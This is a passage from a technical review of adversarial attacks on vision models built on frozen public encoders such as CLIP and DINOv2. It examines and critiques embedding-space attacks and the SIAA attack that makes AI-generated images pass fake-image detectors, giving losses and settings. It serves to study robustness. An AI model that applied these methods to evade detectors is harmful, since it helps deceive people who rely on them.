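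These figures support the shared-encoder argument less directly than they appear to. The surrogate and the victim were both ResNet18 networks, but the researchers trained them from different random seeds, so they did not share weights. The researchers also ran PGD on the surrogate, so it was a transferred attack rather than the white-box benchmark. The experiment shows that centroids work almost as well as a trained head when the attacker has the victim's classes and labelled data for them, but an attacker who knows only the encoder has neither.

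### The label-blind attack

In the second experiment of Abdelkader and colleagues, the attacker knows the victim's encoder but not the victim's dataset, classes or even number of classes. Public encoders often come with the head from their original training, which in this case sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker runs an image through this public classifier, ranks the classes by score, picks one near the top and uses PGD to alter the image so that the classifier assigns it to that class. The image need not belong to any ImageNet class. If the attack makes the public head classify a picture of a frog as a lizard, the victim's head may also stop classifying it as a frog.

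The researchers built the victim by freezing an ImageNet encoder and training a new last layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The paper says the attacker and victim share this encoder, but calls it a ResNet50 in one sentence and a ResNet18 in the next. The attack raised the victim's error from 22.10% on clean images to 66.19% after 80 steps at a budget of 8/255.

Random noise of the same magnitude raised the error to 44.38%, so noise alone could produce about half of the attack's increase. This victim was unusually fragile, perhaps because its inputs were thumbnails enlarged to several times their size. It also still classified a third of the images correctly under the attack, whereas the centroid attack had left accuracy near chance. Knowing the victim's classes seems to help an attacker considerably, although the two victims differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

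The method's loss uses the output of the public classifier, so it also depends on a head, though not the victim's. This puts it between an embedding attack and an ordinary transferred attack. It tests the claim that an attacker can do without the victim's head, but does not show whether the embedding alone is enough.

Abdelkader and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when they aimed for classes the public classifier already ranked high than when they aimed for unlikely ones. This helps explain why some perturbations succeed without access to the victim's head. They infer that the features most easily disturbed in the surrogate are also the most easily disturbed in the victim, even though the two heads come from different datasets. If they are right, the directions in which an image's embedding moves most easily are related to the victim's weights. Encoders learn features that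 separate many kinds of objects, and new heads have to work with the same features.

### A random vector as the target

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, dispensed with classes and used a random target. They draw a vector $z$ whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, then change the image to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and $z$:

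$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, z\big).$$

The attack needs no label, head or second image, and each step takes little compute because it runs only the encoder. In preliminary tests, a random vector worked better as the target than the alternatives tried. The paper's explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so moving toward it means moving away from the original embedding.

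That explanation holds for directions drawn evenly around the origin, but this target has only positive entries. Two long vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so they are far from perpendicular. Perhaps the attack instead pushes all features toward being active at once, rather than only the few that describe the scene. This would disrupt a head that relies on differences between features.

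Halmosi and Jelasity tested the attack on segmentation of street scenes. They scored the victim models by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the classes. A normally trained model scored 74.6. After 120 steps with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, the random target reduced the score to 0.99, and white-box PGD reduced it to 0.64. The random target is chosen without using the victim's decision boundaries, so moving the embedding far from its original position was enough to defeat this model.

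Adversarial training changed the result. On a model trained only on adversarial images, PGD left an mIoU of 11.32 and the random target left 35.09. The attacker could no longer move this model's embedding at will, and knowing the useful direction made a large difference. On two models trained on half ordinary and half adversarial images, PGD left 14.66 and 14.28, the random target left 14.38 and 10.89, and an attack that combined both losses left less than 1. The researchers conclude that these two models were never robust and only obscured the gradients that PGD depends on. An embedding loss can expose such a model because it gets its gradient from an earlier point in the network.

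### Away from the original

The simplest loss has no target and pushes the attacked embedding away from the clean one. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) used the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings as the loss. It tested this loss alone and with a second loss on the transformer's attention maps, which determine how much each part of the picture influences the others. At a budget of only 2/255, the embedding loss alone fooled three ImageNet classifiers on 96.5% to 98.1% of images, compared with 99.8% to 100% for white-box PGD, which used the labels and the classification head.

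With cosine similarity, moving "away" means turning the embedding toward the direction exactly opposite the original, where the similarity is lowest. In the earlier example, reversing (2, 1) gives (−2, −1), and the score changes from 1 to −1. The attacker has flipped the decision without knowing the weights, because reversing an embedding flips the sign of its dot product with every weight vector. With many classes, a full reversal turns the highest-scoring class into the lowest if the linear head scores all classes about equally at the origin.

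The head's scores, however, are more likely to balance near the average embedding $\mu$ than at the origin, which is a reason to subtract $\mu$ first, as Pulfer and colleagues do. They minimise

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big).$$

This mean-centring directs the attack at the part of the embedding that distinguishes one image from another. It helped only a little in the researchers' tests, although they call it necessary. With the MAE encoder, it lowered the victim's accuracy after the attack from 9.2% to 6.2%. With the other three encoders in the comparison (DINO, DINOv2 and MSN), it improved the attack by half a percentage point or less.

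### The backbone attack on hundreds of victims

A loss that works on one victim may fail on another, because each head uses different directions in the embedding. Arakelyan and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They built 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders trained without labels, using four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 102 kinds of flowers, and breeds of cats and dogs. Each classifier had a new head of one or three layers, and they trained either the head alone or the whole network.

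Each classifier took a turn as the victim, and the others built from the same encoder served as surrogates, or "proxies". A proxy might match the victim in everything except the dataset, for example, or differ in everything except the encoder. From about 20,000 such comparisons, the researchers measured how much each piece of knowledge about the victim helps an attacker. Knowing whether the owner had retrained the whole network or only the head helped most, followed by knowing the dataset. Knowing the number of layers in the head hardly helped.

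The backbone attack uses no head and maximises the cosine distance from the original embedding. It transferred better than almost all the proxies, which rely on a guessed head, and came close to the white-box attack. A possible explanation is that a head trained for the wrong task supplies a misleading direction, and the loss stops moving the embedding once the proxy's own decision has changed, while the backbone attack keeps moving it until the steps run out. Consistent with this, the backbone attack changed the victims' output probabilities more, on average, than the white-box attack did.

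The claim that the backbone attack beats strong black-box attacks has much less support. Arakelyan and colleagues compared it with the Square attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. They allowed the Square attack 10 queries per image, although they write that query-based methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. A budget of 10 may be realistic against a provider that limits access, but the result is weak evidence of how the backbone attack compares with a query-based attack that can use thousands of queries.

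Arakelyan and colleagues' findings on fully retrained victims are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. They report that retraining the whole network sharply weakens the proxy attacks, yet describe the backbone attack as highly effective however the owner trained the victim. Pulfer and colleagues used a similar loss and found that full retraining restored most of the victim's accuracy. The two studies used different datasets and encoders, and retraining may have changed the weights by different amounts. Arakelyan and colleagues also count the victim's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

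That way of counting probably affects their averages. Across the 21 encoders, the average transfer rate ranged from 64% to 99% on CIFAR-100 but only from 25% to 50% on the flowers. The highest rates on CIFAR-100 came from encoders trained to colour grey pictures, an early method that tends to give weak features, so some of the counted successes may be mistakes that would have happened without the attack.

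A further experiment compared an attacker who has only the encoder's weights with one who knows every detail of the victim's training but not its weights. The two did about equally well, with the first slightly ahead. However, the second attacker used proxies built from the same public encoder, a ResNet-50, so both attackers had the encoder. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that an attacker who already has the encoder gains little from learning how the owner trained the rest of the model.

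### One image against many tasks

If an attack never uses the head, the same altered image should disrupt every system built on the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues call this a task-agnostic attack and compare it with task-specific attacks, which are white-box attacks on one head. They tested 18 encoders with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. To make the comparison fair, they set every attack to the same distortion, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or the average change of about 2.5 colour levels mentioned earlier.

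Their score, the relative efficiency η, expresses the damage done by one attack as a percentage of the damage done by the task-specific attack:

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{attack}} - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{specific}} - P_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $P$ is the victim's performance on the task. A score of 0 means no effect and 100 means as much damage as the white-box attack. For example, a classifier on the small DINOv2 encoder had 96.3% accuracy on clean images, 7.9% after an attack on the class token and 0% after the task-specific attack. The score is 88.4 / 96.3, or 92%.

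Pulfer and colleagues report η by task for two sizes of DINOv2. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying an attack designed for one task to the other.

| What the attack disrupts | Classification (small / base) | Segmentation (small / base) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 92% / 88% | 86% / 80% |
| Patch tokens | 100% / 100% | 97% / 102% |
| Both kinds of token | 98% / 98% | 94% / 96% |
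| Classification output | 100% / 100% | 85% / 93% |
| Segmentation output | 58% / 55% | 100% / 100% |

The attack on the patch tokens nearly equals a white-box attack on both tasks. A score of 102% is possible because the task-specific attack is only the best that PGD found, not the worst possible one. The choice of tokens also matters. On the small model, an attack on the class token damages segmentation about as much as an attack on the classification output (86% against 85%), and on the base model it does clearly less damage (80% against 93%). So ignoring the task is an advantage only when the attack disrupts the parts of the embedding that all the heads use.

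Across all 18 encoders, the embedding attacks were on average nearly as effective as the task-specific ones. They were much weaker on the I-JEPA and MAE families, but sometimes stronger for classification on DINOv2. On one version of DINOv2, the embedding attack reduced accuracy to 0.2%, compared with 4.4% for the task-specific attack. On MSN the embedding attack was weaker, leaving 9.9% accuracy compared with 5.1%. Smaller encoders were easier to attack, which Pulfer and colleagues attribute to their shorter embeddings.

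An η near 100% is easier to reach when the task-specific attack has already brought accuracy to zero, since a stronger attack could not score any higher. The difference between attacks is clearer at a smaller budget. In Silva and colleagues' test at 2/255, accuracy was 1.9% to 3.5% under the embedding attack and at most 0.2% under PGD. Depth estimation does not have this problem because its error has no upper limit. Silva and colleagues attacked two depth estimators built on DINOv2 at 8/255. The embedding attack raised the typical error from 0.49 to 1.44 on the small model and from 0.46 to 1.07 on the base model, while an attack on the depth head raised it to 2.60 and 2.74. The formula for η gives about 45% for the small model and 27% for the base model. For segmentation on the same two encoders, their figures give 96% and 92%.

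The earlier example suggests a reason for this difference. A segmentation head chooses among many labels for each pixel, so almost any large disturbance will produce a wrong one. Depth is a continuous value with no label boundaries, so the damage depends on how far the attack moves the embedding along the directions that the head converts into distance. The loss on attention maps did slightly better on depth estimation, with errors of 1.50 and 1.35, but it was also much weaker than the attack that used the head.

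For other tasks, Pulfer and colleagues measured only the drop in performance, without a task-specific attack to compare it with:

- CLIP's accuracy in classifying by text fell from 55.95% to 0.03%.
- Image search on DINOv2 fell from a mean average precision of 82.1 to 0.6 with the small encoder, and from 85.2 to 7.4 with the largest, on the easiest set of queries.
- PaliGemma, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them, went from 131.4 to 16.4 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely its captions match those written by people.
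- PaliGemma's accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, and on questions about numbers from 72.5% to 38.7%.

PaliGemma consists of an image encoder and a much larger language model, and the attack used only the encoder. The captions stayed fluent but became wrong. For example, the caption for an image of two black swans on a pond described "some objects on the surface" with a wall behind them. The yes/no result partly reflects chance, since guessing gives about 50%. A language model can also sometimes infer the answer from the question's wording, which weakens the premise that the victim decides only from the embedding.

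In all these tests, the victim received the altered image exactly as the attacker had saved it. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails if the image is resized or flipped, and many services resize every picture users upload.

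## Text embeddings as class targets: the SIAA attack on fake-image detectors

Fake-image detectors, which separate real photographs from generated pictures, are hard to attack knowing only the encoder, because they have a single decision boundary. Musso and colleagues address this with the Surrogate Iterative Adversarial Attack (SIAA), which uses a small substitute for the detector's hidden classification head. SIAA represents each class by a sentence. For a generated picture, it moves the embedding away from the point for "the image is fake" and toward the one for "the image is real".

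### The detectors

Early detectors were mostly convolutional networks and often failed on images from generators absent from their training data. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) found that a simple detector built on CLIP's features needs only a few examples to work well on many generators, including new ones. In *Brought a Gun to a Knife fight* (2025), a linear classifier on a recent general-purpose encoder was over 20% more accurate than the most advanced specialised detectors on images collected outside the laboratory. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes that most earlier work used encoders trained with language, such as CLIP, while recent systems increasingly use the DINO family, which learns from images alone.

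Musso and colleagues built three detectors of this kind by adding a two-layer head to each of three frozen encoders, CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. Swin is a vision transformer that compares parts of the picture within small windows before combining them. They trained the detectors on 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO and 10,000 pictures from latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion.

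The test images came from other sources: 1,000 real photographs and 9,000 pictures from nine generators not used in training, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v5 and Adobe Firefly. Before any attack, the detectors performed moderately well, with an AUC of 0.88 for CLIP, 0.79 for Swin and 0.83 for DINOv2.

In the main experiment, the attacker knows the victim's encoder, training dataset and augmentation (random crops, blurring, compression and other changes that the training program makes to each image). Only the victim's head is unknown, so the attacker trains a substitute head on the same dataset with the same augmentation. Later experiments remove some of this knowledge.

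### Phase one: placing images near sentences

Musso and colleagues plotted the CLIP detector's features before and after the first trained layer of its head. They conclude that the head, not the encoder, groups images by whether they are real or fake. An attack on the encoder's raw output therefore operates in a space where this distinction is only one of many. SIAA first learns a projection that makes the distinction between real and fake images more prominent.

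The image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$ of 1,024 numbers, and CLIP's text encoder turns each of the two sentences into a vector of 768 numbers. The attacker keeps both encoders frozen and trains two linear layers, one for images, followed by a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and one for text. Both produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, which the program scales to length 1. The resulting vectors are $v'$ for the image, $t'_y$ for the sentence that matches its true class $y$, and $t'_{1-y}$ for the other sentence. The method also works for Swin and DINOv2, which have no text encoder, because the new layers create a shared space for images and text.

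Training combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = \lVert v' - t'_y\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \big[\max(0,\; m - \lVert v' - t'_{1-y}\rVert)\big]^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \max(0,\; 2m - \lVert t'_y - t'_{1-y}\rVert)$$

The pull loss draws each image toward the sentence that describes it. The push loss penalises an image that comes within a margin $m$ of the wrong sentence and is otherwise zero. The text loss keeps the two sentences at least $2m$ apart, so that two clusters of radius $m$ around them would not overlap. The total is

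$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{push}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where the weight β grows to 1 over the first 10 of 20 passes through the data. The text loss thus dominates at the start, and the images matter more once the sentences have begun to separate.

Musso and colleagues set $m = 1$. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the text loss reaches zero only when the two text points are exactly opposite. The push loss acts only on images within 60° of the wrong sentence, since unit vectors at that angle are 1 apart.

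However, the image vectors cannot match two opposite points. The ReLU leaves them without negative entries, so no two of them can be more than 90° apart. With β = 1, the formulas give the lowest total loss when the text points are 135° apart and each class of images is 22.5° from its own sentence. This does not prevent the attack, which needs only a clear direction from one class to the other.

### Phase two: one step by hand

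With the projections trained, the attacker runs PGD to increase

$$J = \lVert v' - t'_y\rVert - \lVert v' - t'_{1-y}\rVert .$$

$J$ is negative while the image is closer to its true class and positive once it is closer to the other class. The attack starts from random noise within the 8/255 budget and takes 14 steps.

Suppose each projected vector has only two numbers. "Fake" lies at (0.8, −0.6), "real" lies opposite at (−0.8, 0.6), and a generated picture has $v' = (0.96, 0.28)$.

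1. The distance is 0.894 to "fake" and 1.789 to "real", so $J$ is about −0.89.
2. The gradient of $J$ with respect to $v'$ is the unit vector from "fake" to the image minus the unit vector from "real" to the image. This is (0.18, 0.98) − (0.98, −0.18) = (−0.80, 1.16). Lowering the first number and raising the second will increase $J$.
3. The program traces this back to the pixels. Say that brightening pixel A by one level changes $v'$ by (−0.017, 0.058), while brightening pixel B changes it by (0.008, −0.029). Multiplying by the gradient gives about +0.08 for A and −0.04 for B.
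4. PGD uses only the signs. With a step of two levels, it brightens A by two and darkens B by two, although A has twice the effect.
5. The vector moves to (0.91, 0.45), or (0.90, 0.45) after scaling to length 1, and $J$ rises to about −0.65.

If each further step turned the vector by the same angle, the fourth step would use up a budget of 8 levels and bring $J$ to about 0.10. The generated picture would then be slightly closer to "real". Whether the victim also classifies it as real depends on how well the substitute's decision boundary matches the victim's.

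### Results on three encoders

Musso and colleagues compared SIAA with white-box PGD and with two simpler attacks on the same encoder, PGD-L and the backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues. The backbone attack moves the raw embedding away from its starting point. PGD-L optimises after a learned linear layer like the one in SIAA's image branch, but does not use the sentences. Each cell gives the success rate, then the AUC after the attack.

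| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.32 |
| SIAA | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.49 |
| Learned linear layer, no text | 0.83 / 0.23 | 0.84 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Raw encoder features | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.28 / 0.63 |

On CLIP and Swin, SIAA does as well as an attacker with full access. The raw-feature attack leaves an AUC near 0.5, so the detector's scores no longer carry useful information, but the attack does not reverse them. Musso and colleagues describe the detectors as substantially robust to this attack, which is generous, since a detector that performs at chance is useless even if the attacker cannot choose which images pass.

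On CLIP and Swin, SIAA reverses the detector's ranking almost completely, which matters to an attacker who wants one particular fake to pass.

### What the text contributes

In Musso and colleagues' comparison, most of SIAA's advantage over raw features comes from the learned layer, though they attribute it to the fusion of text and image features. On CLIP, success rises from 0.50 with raw features to 0.83 with a linear layer, then to 1.00 with SIAA, so the layer accounts for about two thirds of the gain. On DINOv2, it accounts for three quarters. The layer probably helps because the largest differences between images in its output are the ones that separate real from fake, so moving away from the original often means moving toward the other class.

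The remaining gain may come from SIAA having a target rather than from language, since PGD-L apparently keeps the backbone attack's objective of only moving away from the original. The study tests no variant that replaces the sentences with two learned class points or with class centroids like those Abdelkader and colleagues used, so it doesn't establish whether the text itself contributes.

The wording of the two sentences probably has little effect on the final result. The text layer receives only two inputs, the fixed embeddings of those sentences. Unless one embedding is a multiple of the other, a linear map with 768 × 1,024 weights can send them to any two points. Training can therefore put the class points wherever the loss is lowest, regardless of what the sentences mean. Even "the image is a cat" and "the image is a dog" would allow the same final arrangement. The wording could still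 affect how training gets there. Similar sentences have similar embeddings, so early updates tend to move both points together.

Without the text, SIAA looks much like an ordinary substitute head. As with class centroids, comparing the distances from $v'$ to two points amounts to applying a linear head to $v'$. Together with the linear layer and ReLU that produce $v'$, this makes a two-layer head, the same depth as the victim's. The attacker has in effect retrained the victim's head on the same kind of data, which makes the near-perfect rates on CLIP and Swin less surprising. The similarity also suggests that the experiments lack another control, in which PGD is run against the output of a plain two-layer head trained with cross-entropy.

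The vulnerability is still real, but the owner of a CLIP-based detector has little to gain from worrying about text encoders in particular, because an attacker could probably attack the detector without one.

### Is DINOv2 really harder to attack?

The DINOv2 detector is the exception in the table, since even white-box PGD fooled it on only 62% of images. Musso and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 has a more stable feature space because its training objectives cover both the whole image and its patches. They also credit its register tokens, extra vectors that absorb some irregular activity inside the transformer. They argue that the objectives and tokens together probably make the loss change more smoothly and remove the sharp gradients that PGD exploits.

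Other tests of the same encoder family found no such stability. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, trained linear classifiers on two sizes of frozen DINOv2 and attacked them on three datasets. With the same budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, white-box PGD reduced accuracy from between 82% and 99% to zero in all six cases. An attack on the embedding alone reduced accuracy to between 0% and 20%. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, reduced accuracy on the small DINOv2 from 94.89% to zero using 50 steps and a budget of only 3/255.

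These classifiers had ten or more classes, so they had more boundaries that an attack could cross than a detector does. DINOv2's embedding might be easy to move in most directions but hard to move in the one that separates real from fake. The evidence therefore shows that DINOv2's embedding is not stable in general, but a detector built on it could still be relatively robust.

The white-box attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Hou, Gao and Liu write in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that robustness tests typically run PGD for 20, 50 or even 100 steps. Musso and colleagues ran 14 steps, to match Arakelyan and colleagues, and do not give the step size.

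The number of steps may matter less than it seems. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, compared 5, 10 and 20 steps against four detectors and found that AUC differed by less than one percentage point. But none of these detectors used DINOv2, and an attack that converges quickly against a vulnerable encoder may need more steps against one that is harder to attack.

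Step size has a larger effect in the published tests. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of adversarial images for testing detectors, compares several settings, each with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. A step of 0.01 (about 2.6 colour levels) reduced the AUC of unseen detectors by 64.8% on average, while a step of 0.05, which exceeds the budget, reduced it by 40.1%.

The similarity of SIAA's images to the originals is a further, weaker hint. Their structural similarity averaged 0.989, where 1 means identical, while Mavali and colleagues' PGD images scored 0.917 at the same budget. SIAA may therefore have left part of its budget unused, although the two studies used different images, which also affects the score.

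Gradient masking can also make a detector look more robust than it is. The model's gradients give the attacker little useful guidance, even though successful perturbations exist. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) reports that many detectors rely on this effect and that starting the attack from a random point is enough to get around it. SIAA already starts at random, so this fix would not raise its success rate. Running the white-box attack for a few hundred steps at several step sizes, with several restarts, would show whether 62% is close to the highest rate possible against DINOv2. Until then, it is safer to treat the figure as a lower bound on the detector's vulnerability.

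### Less data and the wrong data

Musso and colleagues then tested attackers with less knowledge, using the CLIP detector throughout. SIAA succeeded on 98.1% of images when the victim's head had one layer, 100% with two and 99.0% with three, so an owner cannot expect adding a layer to protect the detector.

The other experiments kept the two-layer head and changed the data or the augmentation used to train the attacker's projections. When the attacker did not know the victim's augmentation, the attacker used none.

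| Attacker's training images | Augmentation | Success rate | AUC after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from the victim's dataset | known | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 20,000 from the victim's dataset | unknown | 0.985 | 0.02 |
| 200 from the victim's dataset | known | 0.985 | 0.02 |
| 200 from the victim's dataset | unknown | 0.960 | 0.01 |
| 20,000 from another dataset | known | 0.850 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 from another dataset | unknown | 0.700 | 0.28 |

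With 100 real and 100 fake images, the attack loses only 1.5 percentage points. If a few examples are enough to build a detector by finding a good boundary in CLIP's features, they are enough for an attacker too. The attack needs little data because CLIP's encoder already largely separates real images from fake ones, whereas other low-data attacks rely on different shortcuts.

The origin of the images matters far more than their number. In the mismatched test, the fakes came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the real pictures from two parts of a different collection, one consisting of faces. A projection trained on these images may learn differences in subject or file processing that do not separate real from fake in the victim's data. Augmentation would make it rely less on some of these differences, which could be why omitting augmentation lowers the result by 15 points here but only 1.5 with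 the matching dataset.

Even the worst case, 70%, is well above the 50% that the raw-feature attack achieves with no training images. However, the study does not test the more likely situation, in which an outsider has a few hundred images from another source. The small-data experiment used 200 images from the victim's own training set, and the mismatched experiment used 20,000 images.

### Transfer between encoders

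To test what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong encoder, Musso and colleagues built perturbations on each of three encoders and tried them on the detectors that use the other two. About 56% of the perturbations transferred between CLIP and Swin succeeded, and the detectors' AUC fell to about 0.35. Perturbations built on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector on only 8% to 10% of images, while those built on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector on 31% and the Swin detector on 28%.

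Musso and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between CLIP and Swin to similar training objectives. This is hard to reconcile with their account of DINOv2, which contrasts CLIP's matching of pictures and language with Swin's reliance on labelled images and texture. The CLIP and Swin detectors also shared their training images, augmentation and type of head, which may have helped the attacks that did transfer. These similarities cannot be the whole explanation, because the DINOv2 detector shared them too.

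Eddoubi and colleagues independently tested linear classifiers over DINOv2, using adversarial images built on seven other detectors at once. Their "attack success rate" is the percentage fall in AUC, not the share of images that change class. For DINOv2, AUC fell by 10.1% at a budget of 8/255 and 21.8% at 32/255. For a version with register tokens, it fell by 8.9% and 17.8%, so the registers had at most a small effect.

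A very small vision transformer, included to test the effect of model size, was just as resistant, losing 9.0% and 19.7%. This counts against an explanation specific to DINOv2. The seven source detectors used either CLIP or convolutional networks, and perhaps any encoder unlike them would have resisted the attack. Random noise of the same size reduced the AUC of those seven detectors by 9.8% to 15.9%, so the smaller losses on DINOv2 may have little to do with the attack's direction. Musso and colleagues report no noise control for their 8% to 10% figure.

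SIAA changed few of the DINOv2 detector's decisions, so its success rate was low, but the detector's AUC fell from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.65, a loss of 22% to 28% by Eddoubi and colleagues' measure. Many scores may have moved a long way without crossing the threshold.

The composition of the test set may also be a reason. Nine in ten test images are fake, and the success rate pools both classes. If a detector classifies 80% of each class correctly, the success rate is calculated over 7,200 fake images and 800 real ones. An attack that flipped all the real images but no fakes would then score only 0.10, while the AUC would fall sharply because it weights the two classes equally.

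De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) found such lopsided results in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, where they tested attacks on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images separately. Attacks built on convolutional detectors rarely made CLIP-based detectors classify a fake as real. They more often made them classify a real image as fake, but only with perturbations strong enough to be visible. A test set that is 90% fake would make such a detector look more robust than a balanced set would, though the results on fakes are the ones that matter to someone who wants to pass off generated images as real.

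### How the results compare with other tests of detectors

SIAA's white-box results agree with earlier work except on DINOv2. De Rosa and colleagues attacked four convolutional and four CLIP-based detectors with PGD and two related methods, and all three methods succeeded on 100% of images. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors with a budget of 16/255, including detectors with high accuracy on ordinary images, and reduced the AUC to zero for five and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two.

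Published transfer results are also relevant to whether SIAA's sentences are necessary. Mavali and colleagues built ordinary PGD perturbations on one CLIP-based detector, using its own head, and tested them on another. At a budget of 8/255, the second detector's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.180. When the two detectors were swapped, the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.075. Eddoubi and colleagues found losses of 78% to 95% among three CLIP-based detectors at 16/255. A different detector's head, trained in the usual way, was therefore enough for strong attacks. A direct comparison with SIAA is still needed, because the detectors differed in more than their heads.

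Transfer between different types of encoder is usually much weaker. De Rosa and colleagues measured success rates below 46% between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors at a perturbation budget of 8 colour levels. Eddoubi and colleagues used twice that budget, but their perturbations for CLIP-based detectors reduced the AUC of two convolutional detectors by at most 5.5%. SIAA's 56% between CLIP and Swin falls between these figures and those for pairs of detectors that both use CLIP, which is plausible because CLIP and Swin are different encoders but both transformers.

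De Rosa and colleagues trace the gap to the kinds of detail each network uses. They measured the perturbations' spatial frequencies, which are high for fine texture and low for broader patterns. Perturbations for CLIP-based detectors were concentrated at medium to low frequencies, and those for most convolutional detectors at medium to high ones. When the researchers blurred ordinary images, a CLIP-based detector needed less fine detail than a convolutional one to reach its best performance. A perturbation built for one type may therefore alter information that the other hardly uses.

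Perturbations can also transfer between detectors with different types of encoder. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, perturbations built on a CLIP-based detector reduced the AUC of a convolutional one from 0.856 to 0.164. Both detectors were trained with the same method, which teaches them to distinguish photographs from copies that a diffusion model has reconstructed. An attacker can also avoid guessing by attacking several detectors at once. Eddoubi and colleagues held out each of seven detectors in turn and built perturbations on the other six. At 16/255, the held-out detector's AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. The two convolutional detectors that CLIP-based perturbations had barely affected dropped from 0.99 to 0.13 and 0.26.

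Resizing and compressing images weakens simple attacks. Mavali and colleagues shrank attacked images to 75% of their size and compressed them, as a social network might. The CLIP-based detector that had fallen to 0.180 recovered to 0.615, still well below the 0.895 it achieved on unattacked images after the same processing. An attack optimised against several detectors, with random resizing during optimisation, remained much more effective after this processing and left the same detector at 0.060. This attack also reduced the AUC of HIVE, a commercial detector, from 0.989 to 0.766 in a test of 200 images. SIAA does not use random resizing during optimisation, and its published rates are for images without such processing, so those rates probably overstate how well it would work on uploaded images.

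Mavali and colleagues also tried replacing the encoder with RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP with additional adversarial training, which they kept frozen while training a new linear head. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* concludes that adversarial training cannot be applied directly to detectors, but RobustCLIP received this training before it became part of one. Under the attack with random resizing, the AUC was 0.605 or 0.722, depending on the budget used in the encoder's training, compared with about zero for standard CLIP. On clean images, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.883 or 0.844. But RobustCLIP is public, so an attacker could train SIAA's projections on it just as easily. These results don't show how well it would resist such an attack, because the perturbations tested were built on ordinary detectors.

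## Attacking with little or no training data

An attacker may have few pictures of the kind the victim model classifies, or the model's owner may have had few. The owner's shortage usually helps the attacker, because someone with a few hundred labelled pictures can't train a large encoder and so reuses a frozen public one, whose weights the attacker can download too. Full retraining preserved most of the victim model's accuracy in Pulfer and colleagues' tests, but it takes more data.

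A lack of training data matters much less when the attacker knows the victim's encoder, because the encoder's gradients show how changing each pixel moves the embedding. The attacks differ in what else they need.

| Attack | Pictures the attacker needs | Model the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away from the original | only the picture to alter | victim's encoder |
| Label-blind attack | only the picture to alter | victim's encoder and its public head |
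| Imitation | one guide image | victim's encoder |
| Class centroids | labelled examples of each class | victim's encoder or a surrogate |
| SIAA | labelled real and generated pictures | victim's encoder |
| Data-free universal perturbation | none, except unrelated ones for checking progress | victim's network or a similar one |
| Small no-box surrogate | 20 or fewer, from two classes | none |
| MF-CLIP | labelled examples of the victim's classes | CLIP |
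| UnivIntruder | a large public collection, plus the victim's class names | CLIP |

These counts exclude the images used to train the encoder itself. An attacker without data usually relies on weights that someone else has trained on their own data. Only the small no-box surrogate does not use pretrained weights.

### Universal perturbations without images

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes a model's output when added to almost any picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the first ones by going through training images and adjusting the pattern until it changed most of the predicted labels. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, removed the images. They feed the pattern δ alone into the network and raise the activations at every convolutional layer:

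$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{l}_i(\delta).$$

Here $\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ is the mean activation at layer $i$, and the budget is 10 colour levels out of 255. A pattern that makes every filter respond is meant to drown out the responses that describe the picture. Halmosi and Jelasity's random target may work the same way.

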